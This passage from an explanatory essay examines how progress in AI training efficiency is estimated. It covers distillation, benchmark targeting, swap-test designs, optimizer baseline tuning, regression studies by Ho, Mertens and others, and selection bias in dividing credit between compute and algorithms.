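A reasoning model's smaller size partly offsets the compute it spends on extra tokens. An ordinary model with ten times the training compute would normally have about three times as many parameters, because the best size grows with the square root of compute, so it would need about three times as much compute per token. A reasoning model that matches it while writing seven times as many tokens would use a bit more than twice as much compute per answer.

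Reasoning saves training compute but takes more compute per answer, so the overall saving is large for a developer whose model answers few questions and smaller for one with a billion users. The fixed-target method does not capture this difference because it counts only training compute.

It isn't clear how much of Scher's trend comes from reasoning. The two Qwen models were already close in ability before post-training, despite the 11-fold difference in compute, so reasoning can't fully explain that case.

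### Why catching up is easier

Even if the compute needed for the same result falls tenfold a year for developers who are catching up, those at the frontier may not be improving their methods that fast. The first developer to reach a capability doesn't know which approach will work or how much compute it will take. Later developers know it's possible and can often read how the first one did it. They can also train on the leading model's outputs, which can save a great deal of compute. But the usual count for the later model leaves out the compute that went into the leading one.

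Ho notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model but doesn't help a developer surpass it in the same way. A developer whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train can copy it with much less compute, but has no better model to copy when planning its next 10²⁵ FLOP run. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply Scher's 20-fold figure by the fivefold yearly growth in training compute and conclude that effective compute at the frontier grows 100-fold a year.

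Ho's best guess, which includes post-training, is that methods become about ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Ho also gives a reason to doubt such high figures. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at tenfold a year, methods would have become about a million times as efficient between them, which is hard to believe when their designs are fairly similar. Ho reconciles the two by attributing much of the gain to better data and to algorithms whose advantage grows with scale.

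The fixed-target method can also underestimate progress, because it starts counting only once some model has reached the target. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold figure doesn't measure how much compute earlier methods would have needed to match AlexNet. They give a similar example from Go, where DQN, an earlier game-playing program, might have needed more than a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to reach the same strength if scaled up without new ideas. For this reason, they thought their figure underestimated progress, perhaps by a lot. A fixed-target estimate can therefore miss the biggest improvements at the frontier and still exaggerate the steady progress that follows.

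### How targeting a benchmark inflates the figures

Developers can also raise a model's score by training it on material that resembles the test. This counts as a saving in compute even if the model is no better at anything else. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a benchmark score. If this training adds 3 points, the compute needed will seem to have fallen by a factor of 10^0.3, or about 2. The distortion is bigger when scores rise less with compute. If a tenfold increase adds only 5 points, the same 3 points will look like a fourfold saving.

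Scher's index is vulnerable to this problem because it includes recent tests of skills, such as using software tools, that few developers were training for in 2023. Newer models' training text may also include questions from older tests. Scher acknowledges both limitations but thinks it reasonable to judge models by the tasks people now care about. Ho thinks targeting should make us only slightly more skeptical of fast progress, since models apply some of what they learn to other tasks.

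The GPT-2 reproductions may have the same problem on a smaller scale. Karpathy trained both the $672 model and the $73 one on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Gundlach suggests that this text may simply be closer than GPT-2's to what HellaSwag requires, the sentence-completion test Karpathy used to judge the 2024 model. The NanoGPT speedrun leaves less room for targeting because contestants have to reduce a model's loss on ordinary web text. Its gain averages 1.6-fold a year since GPT-2, which is among the lowest of these estimates, though the contest also excludes real improvements in data.

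## How can a claimed efficiency gain be tested?

The best test is an experiment that varies only the method and the amount of compute. In the cleanest version, researchers run both the old and new methods with both the old and new amounts of compute, then compare the four results. Most of the estimates above compare models that differ in many ways at once, so they can't show what produced an efficiency gain.

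### Reading a swap test

Suppose compute has grown 100-fold and the four runs get these (invented) test scores:

| | Old compute | 100 times as much compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 40 | 60 |
| New method | 50 | 80 |

More compute alone adds 20 points, and the new method alone adds 10. Together they raise the score from 40 to 80, which is 10 points more than the sum of their separate gains. There is no uniquely correct way to divide these extra 10 points, called the interaction, between compute and the method. Compute is credited with 20 points if it is added first and 30 if it is added after the method. Its share of the total gain is therefore between half and three quarters, and any single figure depends on how the interaction is divided.

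The same table can be used to calculate compute-equivalent gains. The old method scores 10 points higher with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would need ten times the old compute to match the new method's score of 50. If the trend continued, it would need 100 times the new compute to match the new method's score of 80. The compute-equivalent gain is therefore 10 at the old scale and 100 at the new one. Some real improvements also save more as compute grows.

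### The model case: optimization software

Programs called solvers find the best answer to planning problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. In a linear program, all the costs and constraints are linear formulas. A mixed-integer program also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, which usually makes it much harder to solve. Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best solvers from the start and end of that period.

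| Source of speedup | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | about 20× | about 20× |
| Algorithms | about 9× | about 50× |
| Total | about 180× | about 1,000× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 42% of the speedup for linear programs and 57% for mixed-integer ones.

Koch and colleagues ran only three of the four combinations of solver and computer, because the new solvers don't work on the old 32-bit computers. They measured the hardware factor by running old code on a Pentium III and on a modern machine, and the algorithm factor by running old and new solvers on the modern machine. They multiplied the two factors to get the totals, which is valid only if the factors don't interact. They probably did interact, since the new solvers could use up to eight processor cores and most of the old code could use only one. Any benefit from the extra cores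 counts as algorithmic progress.

The factor of 50 also covers only problems that both generations of solvers could solve within a day. In one collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of 240 problems even on the modern machine, while the new ones took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. No exact speedup can be calculated for those problems. If each failure is counted as taking the full time limit, the overall speedup is 37-fold with a one-hour limit and 335-fold with a 24-hour limit. Koch and colleagues therefore reported the newly solvable problems separately.

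In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran all four combinations. SAT solvers determine whether a logical formula can be made true. For each combination, the table shows how many of 200 problems three solvers solved on average, with a limit of 15 minutes per problem (range in brackets).

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 (37–73) | 80 (71–93) |
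| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 (77–106) | 191 (188–195) |

The new computer alone adds 27 problems and the new solvers alone add 41, but together they add 138, so about half of the improvement comes from the interaction between them. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. The table supports that conclusion, but not a precise split. The size of the interaction also depends on the problems chosen, because a speedup adds many solved problems only if many were just beyond the time limit.

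In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) applied the same grid to small language models of two sizes. Improvements that they expected to help at any scale gave a combined efficiency gain of up to 3.5-fold. Others, which they expected to need more compute, made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one. Running such a test on frontier models would be too expensive, so researchers extrapolate from small models like these.

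### The untuned baseline

In machine learning, such tests most often mislead because researchers tune the new method carefully and the old one badly. Much of the evidence concerns optimizers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes to its parameters. The usual optimizer for language models is AdamW. Its settings include the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

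A slightly wrong training setting, such as the learning rate, can look like a large difference in efficiency because loss falls so slowly with compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that with a scaling exponent of 0.05, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the speedup claimed for new optimizers remains after proper tuning. Earlier papers had mostly claimed speedups of 1.4 to 2 times over AdamW, and several had used a baseline with settings from GPT-3's recipe. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. An optimizer that is 1.3 times as fast as tuned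 AdamW could therefore appear 2.6 times as fast when compared with the untuned version.

The researchers compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of data to parameters. For each optimizer, they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change did. They did this for six combinations of model size and data, then retuned only the most sensitive settings for six more. For the largest models, they predicted the settings with a formula fitted to the smaller ones.

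To calculate a speedup, they fitted a curve to AdamW's loss at each model size:

L(D) = αD^(−B) + β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and α, B and β are fitted constants. They used the curve to work out how many tokens AdamW would need to match another optimizer's loss, then divided that number by the number of tokens the other optimizer had used.

| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured speedup |
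|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | 1.3–1.4× in small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Soap | 1.4× | 1.3–1.4× in small models, 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters |
| Mars, Cautious AdamW | 2× | below 1.2× on average |
| Sophia | 2× | not significant below 0.5 billion parameters |

Soap's developers made the most accurate claim and were among the few who tuned the baseline separately. At 1.2 billion parameters, the remaining advantage no longer improved scores on other tests. Extrapolating to 7 billion parameters, Wen and colleagues predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW.

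Qiu and colleagues suspected that this decline was itself a tuning problem. They tuned each optimizer at 190 million parameters, then adjusted the learning rate and weight decay for larger models by fixed rules. Muon, Soap and a related optimizer called Shampoo kept an advantage of about 1.4-fold up to 1.4 billion parameters. The advantage quickly disappeared when the settings stayed the same at every size.

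This makes the decline Wen and colleagues found less certain. They adjusted Muon's settings for the largest model, but they checked their formula with a full search only for AdamW. The two groups also used different data and batch sizes, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement. Both groups agree that the advantage in small models is around 1.4-fold, well below the twofold gains others had claimed.

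Using the same settings for both methods can still exaggerate a gain, because those settings may suit one method better. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) compared ordinary Muon with a version that reduces weight decay as the learning rate falls. With shared settings, the modified version appeared to cut the compute needed 1.52-fold. When Xin tuned each version separately, the gain fell to 1.03-fold, because the shared weight decay had been far too strong for ordinary Muon. The remaining advantage grew with model size, but the largest model had only 15 million active parameters.

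*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that careful tuning can almost eliminate the differences between model designs at 1.3 billion parameters. It recommends tuning every model, "not just the new one."

Tuning does save compute. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that some of the best entries in a contest the company ran came from careful tuning of existing components. But if tuning could have saved as much compute with the old method, the improvement corrects earlier waste and shouldn't count as a benefit of the new method.

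### Unfinished runs and hidden costs

An earlier study found a different fault in the baselines. Suppose a standard method and a new one are both set to train for 100,000 steps, and the new one finishes sooner because its steps take less compute. If the two are compared at that point, the standard run is only partway through and its learning rate is still high. Like the short runs in Kaplan and colleagues' study, it performs worse than a run planned for that length would.

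Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, removed this advantage by giving every method the same time budget and a schedule that ended when the time ran out. They tested six methods that were supposed to speed up training, including Sophia, on two older kinds of language model. After 24 hours of training, none beat the baseline on the tasks they used to judge the finished models.

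The AlgoPerf competition's rules were meant to prevent both problems. Entrants could change only the training algorithm, and the organizers timed each entry on identical hardware across eight tasks. In one division, entrants could try five configurations per task, drawn from a range that had to be the same for every task. The other division allowed no outside tuning, and any tuning the algorithm did itself counted as training time. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 18 entries. The winner with outside tuning, a version of Shampoo, took about 28% less time than a tuned baseline, again a speedup of about 1.4-fold. The other division's winner was about 8% faster than its baseline.

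Training time matters because a better optimizer may do more work at each step. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026) tried 23 settings each for the optimizers Muon and AdamW on language models of 18 and 34 million parameters. Muon's average loss over the run was 3–4% lower when both optimizers used the same amount of data, but AdamW's was 3–7% lower when both ran for the same time, because Muon's updates took more than half of its training time.

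Those figures come from tiny models and unoptimized software. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which good software kept the overhead of such optimizers below 10%. But *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a similar problem in image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon made more progress per step, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

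### When an old method does as well

Even a standard method's advantage can depend on the settings. Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for all parameters, while Adam, which AdamW is based on, adapts the step size for each one. Researchers had long regarded plain gradient descent as unsuitable for Transformer language models.

*Is your batch size the problem?* (Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto, 2025) found that stochastic gradient descent can match Adam on the same amount of data if the batches are small and the settings are right. The experiments used a common version with momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. With 16 text sequences per batch, it slightly outperformed Adam on a model with 1 billion parameters.

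That run took 850,000 steps and five days on a single chip. Small batches can't keep a large cluster busy. As the batches grew, gradient descent fell further behind Adam, so Adam's advantage depends heavily on batch size. A comparison at small batches would suggest that Adam saves no compute and would miss its main benefit to a large developer, which is making good use of many chips.

### What a credible claim must report

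Researchers should give both methods the same amount of tuning and report how many settings they tried for each. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, lists nine things to tune in an AdamW baseline, including warmup, batch size and numerical precision. The number of attempts can favor either method. When Akhtar and colleagues simulated picking one setting at random from those they had tried, Muon's average loss was 14% above its best and AdamW's was 8% above. With ten picks, both were within 1%.

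A confidence interval doesn't show whether the baseline was tuned well enough. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a 1.55-fold compute saving for Muon over AdamW, with an interval of 1.49 to 1.63. The interval comes from refitting the scaling law to random resamples of the best runs, so it doesn't account for the chance that more tuning would have helped AdamW.

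The test should cover several model sizes, with tuning or a tested scaling rule at each. One size can't show whether a gain grows or shrinks with scale, and two or three small ones are a weak basis for predicting gains at the frontier. Separate gains can't simply be multiplied to get a total. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9-fold, whereas the product of the individual gains was 21.7-fold.

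Both methods being compared must be able to reach the chosen target, or the size of the gain will depend on an extrapolation. Researchers should compare finished runs on the same held-out text. If the methods split text into tokens differently, loss per token isn't comparable, but loss per byte of text is. Repeated runs from different random starting points show whether a small difference is due to luck.

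A test of the claim should count all the compute used. The usual 6ND formula leaves out the optimizer's work, and so did Qiu and colleagues. Counting steps hides differences in how much compute each step takes, and counting FLOP misses time spent moving data. Clock time includes both but varies between machines, so Kaddour and colleagues suggest multiplying the number of steps by the time each takes on one reference machine. Researchers should report the compute used for tuning separately, since a developer may tune once and reuse the settings. They should also include the compute used for any other model whose outputs they trained on.

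## How do statistical studies divide the credit?

The best-known studies attribute most of the improvement in models to compute, but the exact split depends on assumptions that the data can't settle. Nobody can afford to run a swap test on frontier models, so researchers collect the size, training data, release date and score of existing models and fit one formula to all of them. They then use the formula to predict how combinations that nobody trained would have performed, such as a 2012 design with GPT-3's compute.

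### One formula for 231 models

The well-known estimate that pre-training becomes about three times as efficient each year comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 language models from about 200 papers. For 231 of these models, published between 2012 and 2023, they found the date, the number of parameters N, the amount of training data D, and the loss on a standard collection of text from Wikipedia or the Penn Treebank. They used at most three models per paper so that papers with many similar models wouldn't dominate the fit.

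They started from the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and data go further each year:

L = E + A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and n and d are the yearly rates at which models get better at using parameters and data. A model from year t performs like one from the reference date with e^(nt) times as many parameters and e^(dt) times as much data. Compute is proportional to parameters times data (N × D), so effective compute grows at the rate n + d, and the compute needed for a given loss halves every ln 2 / (n + d) years.

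Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of this formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models left out of the fit. Most versions omit the floor E because the data were too noisy to estimate it reliably. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year (1.8 to 6.3), usually rounded to threefold.

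The estimate is less stable than this interval suggests. When Ho and colleagues revised the paper for a conference, their preferred version of the statistical model gave a halving time of 6.1 months. Pooling the results of many versions gave 7.5 months, with an interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, which corresponds to progress of 130-fold to 1.4-fold a year. Ho and colleagues were skeptical of the fastest rates. Two fixed-target checks in their appendix gave longer halving times, of about 12 and 17 months.

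They also estimated the Transformer's contribution by letting their model assign Transformers a lower loss than other designs with the same N and D. The original paper puts the Transformer's compute-equivalent gain at about 7 (3 to 46), or nearly two years of average progress.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated their trend over 2014 to 2023 and concluded that algorithms had improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth.

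The 22,000-fold estimate is very uncertain, because small differences in the halving time compound. Over ten years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000-fold, but 14.3 months gives 340-fold and 4.5 months gives 100 million-fold. No comparison in the dataset shows a gain as large as 10,000-fold. The extrapolation also assumes that improvements save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues dispute.

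### From a fitted formula to percentages

The simplest way to divide the credit is to compare growth rates. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute, the product of the two, grows 15-fold. On a log scale, compute accounts for ln 5 / ln 15, or 59%, of that growth, and algorithms account for the other 41%.

These are shares of the growth in effective compute. They equal the shares of the improvement in performance only if performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. Otherwise the two causes interact, as in the hypothetical swap test above.

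The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, deals with this by averaging each cause's contribution over every possible order of adding the causes. The table shows this calculation for the 40 points gained in the swap test.

| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 20 | 20 |
| Method first | 30 | 10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 15 |

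Compute therefore gets 62.5% of the credit. Three factors give six orders to average, and four give 24. The shares always add up to the whole gain, but dividing the interaction evenly is only a convention.

Ho and colleagues applied this to four factors: more parameters, more data, and better use of each. The table combines them in pairs. The earliest models are recurrent networks (RNNs), which read text one token at a time. The LSTM is an improved kind of RNN.

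| Improvement | More parameters and data | Better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| RNN (2012) to LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| RNN (2012) to GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) to GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

Across all the pairs Ho and colleagues compared, scale received 60–95% of the credit and algorithms 5–40%. Algorithms' share is smallest in the later comparisons, probably because compute grew unusually fast around 2018 and 2019. They found no sign that algorithmic progress slowed after the Transformer appeared.

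These shares are only as accurate as the fitted formula. Ho and colleagues note in the conference version that the shares come from single best estimates and are only illustrative.

The same approach gave algorithms more credit in image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) fitted a similar formula to ImageNet classifiers and attributed 25–70% of the gains to algorithms, 30–55% to compute and 10–30% to data. Algorithms accounted for 71% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, both trained on the same amount of data, but only 25% of the improvement from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, which was trained on far more images. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

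### Why compute matters most at the frontier

A larger and more recent study lets developers differ in skill. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They left out reasoning models, because they had no figures for the compute those models use when answering. Their measure of performance was MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, with scores adjusted for guessing. They fitted this equation:

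ln(s / (1 − s)) = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score s. Scores follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and taking log-odds straightens the curve. The period effect covers improvements that all developers share, and the developer effect covers a company's lasting advantage. The remainder covers whatever is specific to one model, including any error in its compute estimate.

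Each tenfold increase in compute added β = 0.789 to the log-odds. Models from the last of three periods scored 0.692 higher than models from the first with the same compute and developer. To convert such an effect into a compute-equivalent gain, we can ask how much extra compute would have added as much:

10^(0.692 / 0.789) = 7.5

Shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so the gain was about 3.5-fold per year.

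The same conversion shows large differences between developers. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as a typical small developer, and Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th percentile. Mertens and colleagues suggest that experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning explain this spread.

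They then asked what separates the best early model from the best late one, and did the same for the smallest models that scored at least 15%.

| | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
|---|---|---|
| First model | Llama 2 70B | Flan-UL2 (Google) |
| Last model | GPT-4.5 | Minitron 4B (Nvidia) |
| Change in compute | up 5,000-fold | down 50-fold |
| Log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Log-odds from shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
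| Log-odds from developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Log-odds from remainder | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change in log-odds | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, compute alone would have raised the score by more than the actual increase, but GPT-4.5 did worse than its date, developer and compute would predict, which offset part of the gain. Mertens and colleagues also divided up each model's whole score, instead of the change between two models, and attributed 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. Their headline figure of 80–90% comes from these shares. The shares depend on the amount of compute chosen as the starting point, so the breakdown of the change is easier to interpret.

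The two columns differ largely because of how the models were chosen. To set a new record, a developer can combine every available improvement with much more compute. If compute rises 5,000-fold while shared methods improve 7.5-fold, compute must account for most of the gain. In the other column, the score stays almost the same while compute falls, so better methods must explain the whole reduction. Both results can be true of the same period, because one column describes how developers reach new capabilities and the other describes how they reproduce old ones with less compute.

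Some of the saving in the second column may also come from distillation, because Mertens and colleagues count help from a larger "teacher" model as part of a developer's advantage.

They report that compute explains only 32% of the *variation* in scores among all 809 models, or 45% among models from major developers. Readers could confuse these figures with the 80–90%. Many models differ for reasons unrelated to compute, and 770 of the 809 share just 211 base models, so they aren't 809 separate training runs.

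### How firm is the 80–90%?

One weakness is the estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues relied on the website LifeArchitect.ai for estimates of large proprietary models, and their figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 took only as much compute as Grok 4, compute rose about 600-fold, and compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.2, which is still most of the total gain of 2.5. When they repeated their analysis without any LifeArchitect.ai estimates, compute remained the main cause of progress at the frontier.

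A more serious problem is that the estimated value of compute depends on which models are in the sample. The regressions for different groups of models imply very different amounts of shared progress.

| Sample | Models | Log-odds per tenfold compute | Shared progress over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All developers | 809 | 0.79 | 7.5× |
| Major developers | 122 | 0.89 | 2.2× |
| Major developers, smaller models | 61 | 1.10 | 1.7× |
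| Major developers, larger models | 61 | 0.47 | 51× |

The gains of 2.2 and 1.7 are not statistically distinguishable from no progress. Among larger models, however, a tenfold increase in compute adds only 0.47 to the log-odds, and shared progress is estimated at 51-fold, or about 11-fold a year.

The coefficient for the larger models is arguably the better guide to the frontier. It implies that a 5,000-fold increase in compute explains 1.7 of the 2.5 log-odds gained between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, or about two thirds, and that a 600-fold increase explains about half. The sample of only 61 models is too small to overturn the headline result, but these figures make "more than half" a safer reading than "80–90%".

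### Compute and time rise together

These studies treat algorithmic progress as the improvement that compute doesn't explain, so their results depend heavily on the estimated effect of compute on loss. Suppose the loss of the best models falls 13% a year while their compute grows fivefold. If loss is proportional to compute to the power of −a, effective compute must grow by a factor of 0.87^(−1/a) a year. Dividing that factor by five gives the part due to algorithms.

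| Assumed exponent a | Growth in effective compute | Yearly gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 33× | 6.5× |
| 0.05 | 16× | 3.2× |
| 0.06 | 10× | 2.0× |

All three rows fit the record of the best models equally well. If every model lay exactly on the trend, with five times as much compute as the best model a year earlier, no statistical technique could distinguish them. Only models that used unusually much or little compute for their date provide useful evidence. Ho and colleagues list this among the main limitations of their study, and it helps explain their wide intervals.

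A way around the problem is to measure the value of compute among models that differ in little else. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues did this with three generations of Meta's Llama models. Each generation contains models of several sizes that share a training recipe and similar data. They used the formula

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

and estimated k within each generation. Then they used the average k to work out b, the quality of the algorithms and data, for every model that had set a capability record, leaving out distilled models. On average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

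The result still depends heavily on which generation supplies k.

| Generation | k | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50) |

Each k comes from just four models. Ho, Denain and colleagues doubted the low value for Llama 3.1 but found no good reason to exclude it. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms for their time instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to ninefold.

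This method also gives algorithms and data a bigger share of the credit at the frontier. The capability of record-setting models rose by about 0.55 units a year, and the rise in b would account for 0.3 of that, or a little over half. Mertens and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about roughly the same period. Part of the difference arises because the Rosetta Stone data include reasoning models, which set most of the later records. When Mertens and colleagues added ten reasoning models to their data, compute became less dominant but remained the largest cause.

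### What if better-funded labs also have better methods?

Even if compute and time didn't rise together, the formula that Ho and colleagues used would have another problem, because it treats all developers in a given year as equally skilled. If developers with more compute also have better methods, the formula will attribute the effects of both to compute.

Suppose lab A has ten times as much compute as lab B in the same year, and its methods are twice as efficient. Lab A then has 20 times as much effective compute. A researcher who doesn't know about the better methods will conclude that ten times the compute achieves what actually takes 20 times. Now suppose that over the next year compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold. Because the researcher overestimates the effect of compute, they will credit algorithms with too little of the improvement and estimate only a 1.6-fold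 gain.

If lab A's methods are instead half as efficient as lab B's, the researcher underestimates compute's contribution and mistakes the same threefold progress for 9.6-fold.

*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines how these estimates are biased when hidden quality is correlated with dataset size. The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. Companies with the biggest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with better methods may need less compute to stay ahead and so choose not to scale up. Whitfill ran a simulation using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data, with the true rate of progress set at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much hidden quality varies, which nobody knows.

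Whitfill also roughly estimates the bias. Controlled experiments with a fixed recipe, including Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla data, give an exponent for training data of about 0.37. Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. The rate of algorithmic progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make progress look nine times too fast. True progress would then be only about 12% a year, with a halving time of more than six years instead of 8.4 months.

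This part of the critique is weaker than the rest because the two exponents measure different things. The 0.37 applies only to the part of the loss above the floor E, while Ho and colleagues mostly left the floor out. Under the original Chinchilla values, GPT-3 has a total loss of 1.98, of which the data term contributes 0.22, with an exponent of 0.28. Doubling the data shrinks that term by 18% but the total loss by only 2%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.03 in a formula without a floor. Much of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 may therefore have a cause other than selection. If so, it need not bias the estimated rate of progress, because leaving out the floor shrinks the yearly improvement along with the exponent. Ho and colleagues report that including the floor made no practical difference to their halving times.

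Whitfill calls the ninefold figure a first pass, and the general objection doesn't depend on it. The regression by Mertens and colleagues partly answers that objection, because its developer effects account for a company's lasting advantage. They can't account for the large differences between a company's own models. If a company tests several recipes and puts the most compute into the one that works best, the regression still attributes some of the recipe's effect to compute.

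In the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho called the critique "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal." Ho agreed that the assumption that labs are equally skilled is clearly false, but still thinks the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, because studies with different data and methods keep showing fast progress, as do individual comparisons such as the one between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b.

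That agreement is somewhat reassuring, but nearly all the estimates come from observing models that developers chose to build, so many of them could share the same bias. The GPT-2 reproductions avoid this bias because one person trained the newer model to match a known target. They show slower progress, at 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year. Whitfill would prefer an experiment in which researchers assign compute or algorithms at random. Failing that, they could look for an event that changed how much compute a developer used without affecting its methods.

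### The range of current estimates

Whitfill later co-wrote a study whose estimate agrees with the usual one. According to Epoch AI, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) found that efficiency triples each year, with an interval of 2 to 40 times. They used METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete, and attributed 46% of the growth in that length to algorithms and the rest to compute.

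Company insiders give similar figures but don't show how they reached them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as guessing about fourfold a year in 2025.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates, including those of Ho and colleagues and of Erdil and Besiroglu, and puts efficiency progress at about 2.5-fold a year. The estimate Tadepalli considered most relevant measures the fall in the compute needed to *run* a model at a given level of performance, so the pooled figure is not a pure estimate of training efficiency. Tadepalli wanted to know whether AI research could speed itself up without more compute, and found that the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the answer, more than all the other inputs together.

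The table converts the main estimates to yearly gains. Intervals are 95% unless marked otherwise.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image classifiers, from 2012 | 2.5× | 1.4–8 |
| Ho and colleagues, original | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, conference version | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3.9× | 2.1–12 (90%) |
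| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, 2022–2025 | 3.5× | not given |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Length of tasks | 3× | 2–40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50 (across families) |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 20× | 2–200 (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Four pooled estimates | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5 |
| Anson Ho's best guess, 2026 | All training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50 (80%) |

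Epoch AI has recalculated the interval for Ho and colleagues' study with updated data and now gives a much wider one, 1.5 to 64. Whitfill had also found a bug in the study's code, but the bug barely changed the results.

Estimates for recent models tend to be higher than those for the years before 2023. Progress may have sped up, but the newer studies also use benchmarks that developers target. They also include some gains from post-training, which Ho and colleagues' loss figures exclude. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure a trend in those gains.

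Even if we assume that compute grows fivefold a year, this range leaves the division of credit very uncertain. Compute accounts for 59% of the growth in effective compute if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 41% if it grows tenfold. Across Ho's interval, its share ranges from 29% to 70%.

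## Do better algorithms help only when compute grows?

Better algorithms can help even when compute doesn't grow, but some of the most important ones seem to help far more in large training runs than in small ones. Most statistical studies assume that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it doesn't hold for the biggest change of the period, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. They argue that most of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023 came from applying a couple of ideas at increasingly large scales.

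Their paper came out in November 2025, and they have since revised it. The numbers below are from the current version unless marked as coming from the first.

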